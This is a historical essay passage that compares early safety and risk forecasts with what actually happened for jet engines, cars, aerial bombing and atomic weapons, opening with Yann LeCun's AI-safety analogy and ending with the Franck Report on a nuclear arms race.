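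A turbojet compresses air and burns fuel in it. The hot gas drives a turbine, which powers the compressor, and then pushes the aircraft forward as it escapes. LeCun's choice of 1930 weakens his argument, because Frank Whittle, a young Royal Air Force officer, applied to patent a turbojet that January, and a French engineer, Maxime Guillaume, had applied to patent one in 1921. Nobody had a working turbojet until 1937, but a design existed in 1930, and LeCun himself thinks safety work requires a design. In a Twitter exchange reported by Benzinga, he asked why anyone should be scared of AI "when we don't even have a blueprint".

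Some of the necessary science was older still. In 1926 Alan Griffith, of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, showed that the blades in existing turbines worked badly because they were, in effect, stalled, and that a gas turbine with blades shaped like small wings could be efficient enough to drive an aircraft. His paper was about performance rather than safety, although a stalled compressor can also make an engine surge and lose power. His 1921 paper on how scratches weaken materials is a better example of early safety research. In it, he worked out that a crack will spread when its growth releases more energy than it takes to create the new surfaces. He tested the idea on glass, and other researchers later extended it to metals. Engineers now use the resulting theory to decide how often to inspect turbine blades and aircraft bodies for cracks.

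Someone asking in 1920 how to make a turbojet safe could therefore have found useful work to do. But they could not have known to study scratched glass, and Griffith was not trying to make jet engines safe. LeCun's argument is strongest on this point, because the ways a jet engine fails depend on its details, and engineers discovered many of them by running one. On the first day of tests in April 1937, Whittle's engine sped up out of control because leaked fuel had collected inside it, and his colleagues ran for cover. Someone in 1920 would have been unlikely to predict that leak, however long they thought about it.

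LeCun is right that jet engines became very reliable, but they still fail on rare occasions. In 2018 a fan blade on a Southwest Airlines jet broke from metal fatigue, and debris smashed a window and killed a passenger.

In the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that only a fool would have built the first transatlantic jet and sent it across the ocean with a thousand people aboard without testing it. The magazine's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety. The Comet is also a difficult case for his argument, because De Havilland did test it and the test was misleading.

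LeCun also asked on Twitter why AI engineers should be more scared of AI than aircraft engineers were of flying. Many aircraft engineers were scared. Introducing Wilbur Wright's lecture in 1901, Chanute said the brothers had attempted things that he, Lilienthal and Pilcher had not dared to do. Elon Musk replied to LeCun that planes used to crash frequently until the Federal Aviation Administration stopped manufacturers and airlines from cutting corners. LeCun answered that this took fifty years. Both men overlooked the earlier regulators. Congress had put pilots and aircraft under federal rules in 1926, only 23 years after the first flight. By the time Congress created the modern agency in 1958, the death rate on American airlines had already fallen by more than 90%.

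LeCun and his critics mainly disagree about whether AI failures would be like plane crashes. He accepts that early mistakes with AI may hurt some people, as early cars and aircraft did, but he does not expect them to wipe out humanity. If he is right, developers can learn from each failure as aircraft designers did. His critics answer that this method would be useless if the first serious failure killed everyone. Aviation history cannot settle the disagreement, because no plane crash has threatened more than the people on board and those on the ground below.

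### Safer than a horse

Car promoters compared cars with horses, which were a real danger. Revs Institute's *Been There, Done That* reports that in 1867 horse traffic in New York killed four people and injured forty pedestrians every week. That is about 200 deaths a year in a city of fewer than a million people, or more than 20 per 100,000. American road deaths peaked at about 29 per 100,000 in 1937, so horse traffic in a crowded city could be nearly as deadly per person as American roads were in their worst year.

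*The Horseless Age*, an American magazine founded in 1895, emphasized this danger. One of its reporters wrote of the runaway horse that "scarcely a day passes that someone is not killed or maimed". The magazine was hardly neutral. The cover of its first issue, a copy of which is at The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, describes it as a journal devoted to the interests of the motor vehicle industry. But some of its readers had personal reasons to agree. Automobile and American Life's *The Automobile for Better or Worse?* (2014) retells the magazine's story of Carlos Booth, an Ohio doctor whose horse bolted in 1895 and nearly killed his wife. Booth read about a motor race in Paris at around the same time and immediately designed his own car.

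Outside the trade press, people also thought cars were safer than horses. The historian James Flink, in *The Car Culture*, quotes an 1899 issue of *Harper's Weekly* on the many people who felt safer on a machine than behind an animal with "a mind of his own". Many also believed that a car at twenty miles an hour could stop in less space than a carriage at a moderate trot.

In 1910 an American newspaper argued that cars were safer than horses, in an article reprinted in Click Americana's *Automobiles were the safest way to travel back in 1910*. It cited census figures for 1909, which showed 2,152 deaths from horses and horse-drawn vehicles and 632 from cars. But the country had about 26 million working horses and, by Flink's figure, 458,500 motor vehicles, or 57 horses for every motor vehicle. Horses caused 3.4 times as many deaths in total, so the death rate per motor vehicle was about 17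 times the rate per horse.

That calculation overstates the car's relative danger, because many of those horses worked on farms, far from crowds. Legally Sociable's *Figures* (2012) gives 16.9 deaths for every 10,000 horse-drawn vehicles in Chicago in 1916. Cars killed about 1,600 people across the United States in 1910, or 35 for every 10,000 vehicles. (The newspaper's total was lower because it was a year older and the census covered only part of the country.) On these rough figures, a car was about twice as deadly as a horse-drawn vehicle, rather than 17 times as deadly.

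It was also hard to decide which accidents to blame on horses. A French newspaper counted more accidents from horses than from cars in 1902, but *Kleiner's Korner* notes that there were many more horses, and that the accidents happened mainly when a horse swerved away from a car.

### One car and millions of cars

The promoters' main mistake was to compare one car with one horse. The number of deaths depends on three things:

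deaths per year = number of vehicles × miles per vehicle × deaths per mile

Between 1910 and 1930 the number of American motor vehicles rose about 58-fold, to nearly 27 million. Deaths per vehicle fell by two-thirds, yet total deaths still rose almost twentyfold. US government figures show the same pattern over the following decades:

| Year | US road deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
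|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 1,600 | No reliable figure |
| 1920 | 12,200 | About 25 |
| 1930 | 31,200 | 15.1 |
| 1940 | 32,900 | 10.9 |
| 1950 | 33,200 | 7.2 |
| 1960 | 36,400 | 5.1 |
| 1970 | 52,600 | 4.7 |
| 1980 | 51,100 | 3.3 |
| 1990 | 44,600 | 2.1 |
| 2000 | 41,900 | 1.5 |
| 2010 | 33,000 | 1.1 |
| 2020 | 39,000 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 39,300 | 1.2 |

Driving a mile is now about twenty times safer than it was in 1920, but Americans drive so much more that three times as many of them die in crashes. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes killed 1.19 million people worldwide in 2021.

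Promoters in the car industry foresaw mass ownership but did not work out how it would affect the number of accidents. Albert Pope, a leading manufacturer, predicted in 1900 that the big American cities would have more cars than horses within ten years, which turned out to be too early. Flink found that nobody at the time foresaw all the harm that mass ownership would cause, including deaths in accidents and the effects of exhaust fumes, to which oil companies later added lead.

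They made the same mistake about congestion. In 1902 *The Car*, a British magazine, predicted that motor cars would ease traffic by "one hundred percent", because they would free the space taken by horses and move faster. This would have been true if each car had replaced one carriage and nobody had made extra journeys.

The error in the popular belief about stopping distances grew with speed, because a vehicle's energy and braking distance both increase with the square of its speed. A car at 40 miles an hour has 16 times the energy it has at 10, roughly the speed of a trotting horse. Even if the belief was correct at 20 miles an hour, it was wrong at much higher speeds.

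### Warnings about speed

A few people in the motor trade saw this danger. In 1895 a writer in *The Horseless Age* complained of a "speed craze" and said that 30 to 40 miles an hour was not "conducive to safety". He was right about the roads he knew, which cars shared with horses, pedestrians and playing children. A car travelling at about 40 miles an hour kills roughly half the pedestrians it hits. Jalopnik's *Time To Enjoy Some Century-Old Bad Takes* makes fun of him by imagining taking him for a drive at 75 on a modern motorway. The writer correctly predicted the kind of harm, but didn't say how large it would be.

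Members of the public said much the same. A letter writer told The Spectator in 1899 that banning cars would be absurd, but asked for speed limits and predicted that nothing would happen until "a Royal Prince breaks his neck". Flink found that in the United States even the fiercest campaigners against speeding insisted they had nothing against cars. By 1906 most states had speed limits of 20 to 25 miles an hour on open roads, but they relaxed these limits as more people bought cars. Checks on drivers were weak too. In 1909 only twelve states and the District of Columbia required every driver to have a licence, and in most states that issued licences people could get one by post.

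According to Cincinnati Magazine, campaigners in Cincinnati began collecting signatures in June 1922 for a law that would require every car in the city to have a "mechanical speed regulating device". The law would have limited cars to 25 miles an hour. Planetizen reports that the motor industry fought the proposal by writing to motorists and enlisting dealers and local car clubs. Voters rejected the measure in 1923.

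Scientific American's *Why America's Love Affair with Cars Is No Accident*, drawing on the historian Peter Norton, describes how the industry then ridiculed people who walked in the road as "jaywalkers", and how the American Automobile Association supplied schools with lessons that taught children to keep off the streets. No large city tried the Cincinnati device, so nobody can say how many lives it would have saved. Since July 2024 the European Union has required every new car to have a system that warns drivers when they exceed the speed limit or slows the car down, although drivers can override it.

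## Use in war: bombing from the air and the atomic bomb

Warnings that aircraft would attack cities came more than a century before the first human flight, and warnings about atomic weapons came before the discovery of the atomic nucleus. In both cases practitioners correctly foresaw the kind of harm, but they were often wrong about its size, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. They were worst at predicting how the new weapons would change war.

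### Bombs from airships

Lana de Terzi wrote in 1670 that an airship could stop above any city and land soldiers there, and that its crew could throw down fire and bombs on ships, houses and castles from too high up for anyone to shoot back. Most of this happened. An Italian pilot threw the first bombs from an aeroplane in Libya in 1911, and German airborne troops captured Crete in 1941. But he was wrong to think the attackers would be safe. More than 55,000 airmen of the RAF's Bomber Command died in the Second World War.

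Governments tried to restrict bombing from the air before anyone had a useful bomber. In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague adopted a declaration against dropping explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. Some delegates wanted a permanent ban, but William Crozier, an American army officer who specialised in artillery, persuaded the conference to limit it to five years. He argued that bombs dropped from the balloons of the day could not be aimed, so they would kill bystanders. He thought a steerable aircraft might one day hit the exact place that decided a battle, which would shorten the fighting and spare everyone else.

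Crozier was much too hopeful about accuracy. In 1941 a British review of night bombing found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. The ban had lapsed before aeroplanes could carry a useful load of bombs. A second conference renewed it in 1907, but Germany and France did not sign.

### Orville Wright's letter of 1917

In a letter of 21 June 1917, reprinted by Smithsonian Education, Orville Wright wrote that he and Wilbur had thought their invention would make further wars "practically impossible". The French Peace Society had thought so too and given them medals. Chanute had expected bombs to frighten governments into keeping the peace, but Orville had expected aircraft to prevent war by making surprise attacks useless. Without surprise, a country could beat an equal opponent only by wearing it out, and he assumed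 no government would start a war on those terms.

Orville was partly right about the fighting. Pilots on the Western Front watched the other side's preparations, and he blamed the deadlock on both armies knowing "exactly what the other is doing". But the governments went on fighting. In an interview that *Harper's Magazine* published in April 1917, which HistoryNet describes, Orville still said that aircraft would help to prevent future wars, and that European governments would never have gone to war if they had foreseen the deadlock. University of Houston's *Orville Wright and Flight* finds him oddly unconnected to the violence that air power was causing. In December 1941 the Japanese navy used aircraft to make a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor.

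The part of the letter that Smithsonian Education reprints contains nothing about bombing. Eight days before Orville Wright wrote it, German bombers had attacked London and killed 162 people, the worst raid on Britain of that war according to *Air raid casualties in the First World War* (2015). He wrote the letter more than thirteen years after the first flight, so it is weak evidence of what the brothers believed in 1903. They had military uses in mind by 1905, when they offered their machine to the US War Department.

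### Fifty casualties per ton

British officials made far more exact forecasts between the wars. For *Problems of Social Policy*, a volume of the official history of the Second World War, Titmuss (1950) searched the government's papers to find out how officials had made them.

His chapter *The Expected Attack* begins with the raids of the First World War, when the Germans dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 per ton. In 1924 the Air Staff, the senior officers who planned for the RAF, looked at London separately. Sixteen night raids there in 1917–18 had caused about 52 casualties per ton and two day raids 121. The Air Staff settled on a round number for crowded areas and assumed that a third of the casualties would die:

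casualties = tons of bombs × 50

The number stayed the same while estimates of the German bomb load grew. The last column below multiplies each estimate by fifty.

| Date of estimate | Expected weight of attack | Casualties per day at 50 per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 tons a day | 3,750 |
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, falling to 50 | 5,000, falling to 2,500 |
| 1934 | Up to 150 tons a day | 7,500 |
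| 1937 | 644 tons a day, with perhaps 3,500 on the first | 32,200, with perhaps 175,000 on the first |
| 1939 | 700 tons a day for a fortnight | 35,000 |

In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed that an attack might last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At fifty casualties per ton, that implies about 600 tons a day. Titmuss's next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, describes how other departments used such figures. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office expected to burn bodies in lime, because coffins would need 20 million square feet of timber a month. In April 1939 local authorities received a million burial forms. By then most senior civil servants did not know where the figure of fifty casualties per ton had come from.

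The Germans dropped about 71,000 tons of bombs on the United Kingdom over more than five years, roughly twice the 36,000 tons that the sixty-day forecast implied. Those attacks killed 62,464 civilians in Great Britain, about a tenth of the number forecast. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss puts the casualty rate in large cities in 1940–41 at 15 to 20 per ton, including four or five deaths. The forecasters had expected about 17 deaths per ton.

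Airminded's *Repost* (2008) combined the most pessimistic official assumptions and found that the expected attack was about a hundred times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940–41.

### Why the multiplier was wrong

The Air Staff had taken its figure from a small sample. German crews had dropped only about 21 tons in the sixteen night raids, and two of the raids caused more than 40% of the casualties. One disaster, at a printing works in Long Acre, killed 38 people and injured 85. The total of 1,088 casualties also included 130 from British anti-aircraft shells and 28 from a rush for a shelter. A later official history put the weight of bombs at about 24.5 tons. With that weight, and without the 158 casualties the bombs did not directly cause, the rate falls to 930 ÷ 24.5, or 38 per ton.

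Even 38 is about twice the rate of 1940–41. The number of casualties a ton of bombs causes depends on how many people are within reach. In early 1941 a ton caused about 3 casualties in parts of the London region with fewer than five people to the acre, and about 20 where there were more than forty. Many Londoners left or went to shelters, whereas the Air Staff's calculation assumed they would stay where they were while thousands of tons of bombs fell. The government had planned evacuation and shelters because it believed the forecast, so the forecast was partly self-defeating. But Titmuss also blames the error on uncritical use of old figures, exaggerated ideas of German air power and a lack of research on explosive bombs, because the government had been unwilling to pay for it.

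Officials had better numbers. Bombing across the whole of Britain in 1914–18 had caused 16 casualties per ton. That rate turned out to be about right for the cities of 1940–41, though partly by luck, since it averaged raids on crowded and empty places. Barcelona's experience in the Spanish Civil War was more relevant. In 1939 the Home Office learned that 730 tons of bombs dropped there over almost the whole war had caused 17.2 casualties per ton. But it had already raised its own multiplier to 72, using reports of a few especially deadly raids on the city in March 1938.

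The forecasts of panic were based on even less evidence. In 1938 eighteen mental health specialists told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures, that meant 3 to 4 million cases in six months. The police asked for 17,000 soldiers to control the crowds they expected to flee London. A professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the ministry in May 1939 that he had seen no marked increase in serious mental illness during the bombing there, and the predicted mass breakdown did not happen in Britain either. Titmuss read thousands of official papers and found hardly any basis for the fear except instinct.

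Officials prepared for mass graves and hysteria but overlooked homelessness. For every civilian the bombs killed, about 35 lost the use of their homes, and by June 1941 roughly 2.25 million people had been homeless at some point. This counts as a miss, even though homelessness was much less frightening than the harms officials had predicted.

The forecasters were wrong about Britain, but bombing could be as deadly as they had feared. On the night of 9 March 1945, American aircraft dropped about 1,700 tons of incendiary bombs on Tokyo and killed around 100,000 people. The rate of about 60 deaths per ton was more than three times what the British had feared. The multiplier covered only high explosive, although Winston Churchill had told the House of Commons in 1934 that incendiary bombs were the most dangerous form of air attack.

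Exaggerated warnings can also do harm. Churchill later wrote that before the war ministers had to imagine "the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter" if they quarrelled with Hitler. A forecast that was ten times too high probably made them less willing to resist him, though nobody can say how much the fear of bombing contributed to the concessions they made in 1938.

### Before fission

In 1904 Frederick Soddy made his warning about atomic energy more explicit, telling British military engineers that anyone who learned to control its release would have a weapon that could destroy the earth. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, only weeks too early, and a world war with atomic bombs in 1956, eleven years after real ones were used. In the novel, the war's survivors set up a world government. Szilárd (1968), in *Reminiscences*,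 a memoir his widow helped edit from tape recordings, said that he read the novel in 1932 and regarded it only as fiction.

The memoir's editors give two versions of Ernest Rutherford's "moonshine" speech of September 1933. In the version his biographer printed, Rutherford said that scientists were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for it to have commercial value. This goes much further than saying that the existing methods did not work. He was right about those methods, because experimenters fired particles at atoms, nearly always missed, and used far more energy than they released.

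Szilárd read a newspaper report of the speech and, as he told it, thought of a way round the problem while crossing a London street. Neutrons, which physicists had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel them. If an element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could release two more:

neutrons after n steps = 2ⁿ

After 81 steps the number is about 2.4 × 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. An experimenter would need to supply only the first neutron.

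Szilárd did not know of an element that behaved like this. On the blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein concluded that Szilárd's 1934 patent described no bomb and hardly even a reactor. In one of its examples, carbon and beryllium pass neutrons back and forth, so each reaction leads to only one more. In another, beryllium turns one neutron into two, but this uses energy instead of releasing it. Szilárd also relied on particles made of two or four neutrons, which nobody had observed. A reader of the blog replied that Rutherford had suggested such particles in 1920, so the idea was less eccentric than it sounds.

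Szilárd understood the danger better than the mechanism. Katja Grace, whose study AI Impacts quotes, found that his mid-1934 patent amendments covered the critical mass, the amount of material needed to keep a chain reaction going, and the possibility of an explosion. Britain's War Office declined to keep the patent secret. In February 1936 he offered it to the Admiralty, which accepted. In his accompanying letter, he explained that the process could lead to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs" and that other countries might use them.

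This forecast of size was good. The Hiroshima bomb exploded with the force of about 15,000 tons of TNT, more than 2,000 times that of the largest conventional bomb of the war and more than 100,000 times that of a common 500-pound bomb.

But Szilárd could not find the element he needed. He asked the chemist Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to test all 92, but Weizmann could not raise the money. Szilárd's favourite candidate, beryllium, looked promising only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. That week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann submitted the paper that led to the discovery of fission, the splitting of uranium. Szilárd heard the news in January and cancelled his letter.

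### Fermi's ten per cent

The discovery of fission made the chain reaction much easier to think of. Toby Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that only two people are known to have had the idea in the previous six years. Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer then each had it within about a week. Szilárd's five years of thinking had given him hardly any lead, and he was in bed with a cold for that short time.

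When Szilárd recovered, he asked his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi to tell Fermi that they should keep the matter secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Asked to explain, he said there was a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium would release enough neutrons, and that by remote he meant 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. The story comes from Szilárd, who was hardly neutral, but it shows clearly how he and Fermi disagreed. Both men wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unproven idea, while Szilárd thought it meant assuming the idea would work and preparing for it.

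A single case cannot show that 10% was a bad estimate. In March 1939 Szilárd and Walter Zinn and, separately, Fermi's group found that fission releases neutrons. Many people still doubted that a chain reaction was practical. aleph.se's *Don't Worry* describes a reassuring article of the same title, published two years before the American bomb project began, as an honest account of what scientists knew.

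### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

By then two refugee physicists at Birmingham University had worked out how to make a bomb. Around February 1940, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Otto Frisch asked Rudolf Peierls what would happen in a large lump of pure uranium-235, the rare, lighter form of uranium that makes up 0.7% of the natural element. Peierls had published a theory of critical mass a few months earlier but had not put numbers into it. The two men now did so and set out the results for the British government in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940).

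They began with the reason most physicists thought a bomb impossible. Ordinary uranium is mostly uranium-238, which absorbs too many neutrons. Experimenters had tried mixing uranium with water to slow the neutrons, since slow ones split uranium-235 more easily. But a slow neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach another nucleus. The uranium would heat up, burst its container and spread out before much of it had split, so the explosion would be no stronger than one from ordinary explosives.

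Frisch and Peierls saw that a bomb made of pure uranium-235 would not need slow neutrons. They argued that fast neutrons would split nearly every nucleus they hit, so neutrons would multiply about every four billionths of a second, some 25,000 times faster than with slow neutrons. Much of the energy would be released before the metal flew apart. Ord reports that the American programme did not consider this kind of bomb for two years, until the British pointed it out.

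Their next step was to calculate the critical mass. Neutrons escape through the surface of a sphere and cause fission inside it, so a small sphere loses too many and a large one gains more than it loses. They assumed a fission cross-section, the effective size of the target that each nucleus presents to a neutron, of 10⁻²³ square centimetres. On that assumption a neutron travels 2.6 centimetres on average before it hits a nucleus, and:

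critical radius = 0.8 × 2.6 cm = 2.1 cm

critical mass = 4/3 × π × (2.1 cm)³ × 15 g/cm³ ≈ 600 g

The true figure for a bare sphere of uranium-235 is about 47 kilograms, so Frisch and Peierls's estimate was too low by a factor of about 80. Their main error was in the fission cross-section, which is about an eighth of what they assumed. The critical radius is inversely proportional to the cross-section, and the mass is proportional to the cube of the radius, so this error alone would make the answer about 500 times too small. Other errors partly offset it. Uranium metal is denser than they assumed, and they left out the effect of nuclei scattering many escaping neutrons back into the sphere. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) calls the estimate "far too low" but the analysis "fundamentally sound".

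For the energy of the explosion, they derived a rough formula:

E = 0.2 × M × (r² ÷ τ²) × (√(r ÷ r₀) − 1)

Here M is the mass of the sphere, r its radius, r₀ the critical radius and τ the time in which the number of neutrons grows about 2.7-fold. The energy is zero at the critical size and rises quickly above it. For a sphere of 4.7 kilograms, Frisch and Peierls got 4 × 10²⁰ ergs, about a tenth of all the energy in the uranium. That equals roughly 10,000 tons of TNT, though they cautiously wrote "several thousand tons of dynamite". In a shorter, less technical companion paper, they gave the force of the bomb as 1,000 tons.

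The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 times as powerful as that, but it contained 64 kilograms of uranium, far more than they had thought necessary, and less than 2% of it split.

Frisch and Peierls also explained how to set the bomb off by keeping the uranium in two pieces, each too small to explode, and bringing them together at the last moment. The Hiroshima bomb worked on this principle, but the Americans had to fire one piece at the other down a gun barrel instead of pulling the pieces together with springs, as Frisch and Peierls had proposed.

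Frisch and Peierls thought a bomb needed only about 600 grams of uranium-235, so they expected to separate enough within months at a cost that was "certainly not prohibitive". They proposed 100,000 tubes that would produce 100 grams a day. At that rate, 600 grams would take six days, but the 64 kilograms of uranium in the Hiroshima bomb would take 21 months. Separating uranium-235 used about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb. Their error may have helped bring the bomb about, since an accurate figure in early 1940 would have made it look much harder to build.

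| Quantity | Frisch and Peierls | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission cross-section | 10 × 10⁻²⁴ cm² | About 1.2 × 10⁻²⁴ cm² | 8 times too high |
| Critical mass, bare sphere | 0.6 kg | About 47 kg | 80 times too low |
| Explosive force | 1,000 tons | About 15,000 tons | 15 times too low |
| Share of the uranium that splits | About 10% | Under 2% | About 7 times too high |
| Share of energy in lingering radioactivity | About 20% | About 10% | Twice too high |
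| Time to separate enough uranium | Several months at best | About two and a half years from the start of construction | Several times too short |

The critical size was the number they got most wrong, but they had called it "the only uncertainty" in their conclusions and added that a larger critical size would make the bomb harder to build.

Their warning about radiation was correct in principle but did not match what happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They expected a radioactive cloud to kill everyone in a strip stretching several miles downwind, and the ground near the explosion to stay deadly for days. They wanted squads in lead-plated vehicles to measure the danger and keep people out. Both bombs exploded about 500 metres or more above the ground, so most of the radioactive material rose into the upper air. The radiation that killed people there came mainly from the explosion itself,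 in the first minute. Bombs that explode at ground level do produce the kind of deadly fallout they described.

Frisch and Peierls also warned that nobody could use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They were right about the deaths. By the end of 1945 about 140,000 people had died in Hiroshima and about 70,000 in Nagasaki, mostly from blast and burns. But they were too optimistic about governments, since Britain formally agreed in July 1945 to the use of the bomb against Japan.

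### What Szilárd's warnings achieved

Grace (2015) credits Szilárd with three successful predictions. MIRI lists them as the chain reaction, the enormous power of a bomb based on it, and the importance such bombs might have in the conflict with Germany. The third deserves less credit, because Germany surrendered ten weeks before the Americans tested their first bomb, and German scientists never came close to building one.

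The patent achieved very little. Grace could not tell whether Szilárd meant it to hide the idea or to interest the armed forces, but it did neither. Wellerstein thinks Szilárd wanted official attention. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace), he said the patent helped mainly by keeping Szilárd interested in the subject until fission was discovered. He also said the physicists who ignored Szilárd in 1934 were not foolish to do so, because the scheme depended on a reaction that nobody had seen.

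Szilárd's secrecy campaign had more effect, although it failed at first. In February 1939 he asked Joliot-Curie not to publish results on neutrons from fission, but the French group published in March. Fermi then insisted that secrecy made no sense. The head of physics at Columbia University agreed to publish the American results too, partly because Rabi had found that a physicist in Illinois already knew about them. Szilárd himself had told that physicist and sworn him to secrecy. Grace concludes that the French paper prompted several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes. Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April, a week after a second French paper.

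The campaign was more successful in 1940. Fermi had measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs, a figure needed to design a reactor, and Szilárd asked him to keep it secret. Fermi lost his temper, but Columbia withheld the figure. Early the next year a German physicist, Walther Bothe, made the same measurement with impure graphite and got a result that made graphite look unsuitable. Fermi's figure might have revealed the mistake. The German programme relied instead on heavy water, which was very scarce. Grace thinks Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the Germans, but that this may not have mattered, because they fell far behind for other reasons. Wellerstein regards the secrecy campaign as Szilárd's most important contribution, since it got physicists used to reviewing papers for security before the army took over.

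Szilárd's best-known action, drafting a letter to President Roosevelt, seems to have mattered least. The letter, which Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warned that Germany might build atomic bombs. Roosevelt set up a committee, which met in October. Szilárd recalled an army officer there arguing that morale wins wars, not weapons. The committee promised $6,000 for graphite and experiments, but the money did not arrive until the following spring. Szilárd said that nobody in the United States experimented on a chain reaction in natural uranium from the end of June 1939 until the money arrived.

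The decisive push for the American bomb project came from Britain. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum led to a British committee, which concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. Its report went to Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American committee, who filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British project, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered. He convinced American physicists, who helped him win over the key officials. Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research, took control of the work and got it into production in late 1942. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the last three years of the war as in the three before.

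Wellerstein doubts the bomb would have arrived any later without Einstein's letter, though he admits this is speculation and that the committee may have kept some useful scientists from taking other war work. Bush's forecast in late 1942 was closer on the date than on the cost. He expected bombs around the end of 1944 for $400 million, and the first was ready in July 1945 after the project had spent about $2 billion.

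Szilárd, Wigner and their colleague Edward Teller also hoped the bomb would force nations to accept controls strong enough to end all war, much as Chanute and Orville Wright had hoped aircraft would. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but wars have continued. By the spring of 1945, with Germany nearly beaten, Szilárd was more worried that dropping the bomb on Japan would start an arms race.

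## Arms races and the spread of nuclear weapons

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, a pioneer of atomic theory, feared a nuclear arms race before Szilárd did. Bohr learned about the bomb project after he escaped to England in the autumn of 1943, and he soon began to worry about what the Allies would do to one another once they had beaten Germany. Physicists could not calculate this, because it depended on how governments would react.

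### Bohr's appeals of 1944

In a memorandum for President Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, Bohr warned that without an agreement on control, the bomb's temporary advantage might give way to "a perpetual menace to human security". He later made the memorandum public in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950). He wanted the Allies, including the Soviet Union, to discuss control before anyone used the weapon. In March 1945 he added that bombs would probably soon become easier to make, so any country with a large industry might build them. Inspectors would therefore need access to every major industrial and military plant.

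Churchill met Niels Bohr for half an hour in May 1944. Bohr's son Aage, who was there, recalled that the prime minister lectured them "like schoolboys", according to johnw in *the thinkability of nuclear weapons*. Roosevelt talked to Bohr for an hour and a half in August and seemed to like his ideas. Three weeks later the two leaders agreed in writing not to tell the world about the bomb. They also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities, according to the text reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944).

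Vannevar Bush, who had pushed the American project into production, shared Bohr's fear. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* recounts that he told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts. Bush and his colleague James Conant thought the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years, and proposed an international body with free access to every atomic laboratory and factory. Neither Bush nor Stimson passed the proposal on to Roosevelt.

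Bohr was right about the competition. He also expected other countries to meet an early offer with "loyal co-operation", but this was never tested because nobody made the offer. There are reasons to doubt it. Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies when President Truman hinted at it in July 1945, so disclosure would have told him little. The United States proposed international control in 1946, in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites one explanation from an earlier study, that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. But by then the Americans had used the bomb and had a monopoly to protect, which is the situation Bohr had wanted to avoid.

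### The Franck report

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, including Szilárd, made a more detailed forecast. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that America could not keep the bomb to itself for long. They wrote that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could repeat the American work within a few years, however well the Americans hid it. Buying up the world's uranium would not help, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and probably had large deposits of its own. They also warned that a bigger stockpile would not make America safe, because an enemy who feared being outnumbered might be tempted to strike first.

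The Franck Report concluded that without an agreement the nuclear arms race would start "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. It estimated that other countries might need three or four years to make up the American head start and eight or ten to draw level.

This led them to oppose a surprise attack on Japan, whatever the chances of international control. They argued that if control was achievable, America should demonstrate the bomb to the world on a desert or a barren island, because other countries would not trust one that had built such a weapon in secret and used it without warning. Keeping the bomb hidden for as long as possible made more sense if control was hopeless, because the arms race would then start later, with America further ahead.

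The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The forecast of when it would catch up with the United States was right about technology, since both countries had tested hydrogen bombs by 1955. It was wrong about numbers, because the United States then had about 2,400 warheads and the Soviet Union had about 200. The Soviets did not match the American total until the late 1970s.

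Franck and his colleagues underestimated how quickly the bomb would become more powerful. They expected one equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years, but the first test, five weeks after their report, was about that powerful. In 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb equal to 15 million tons. Franck's group also misjudged the American public, which they thought might not support using such a weapon first. In a Gallup poll in August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

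Franck and colleagues' claim that surprise use would bring on the race is harder to judge. Stalin had had a small bomb project since 1943, and he turned it into a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, so the attack probably sped up his project. But they also expected a race after any demonstration that did not lead to an agreement. They were right that there would be a race, but how much the surprise contributed to it is unknown.

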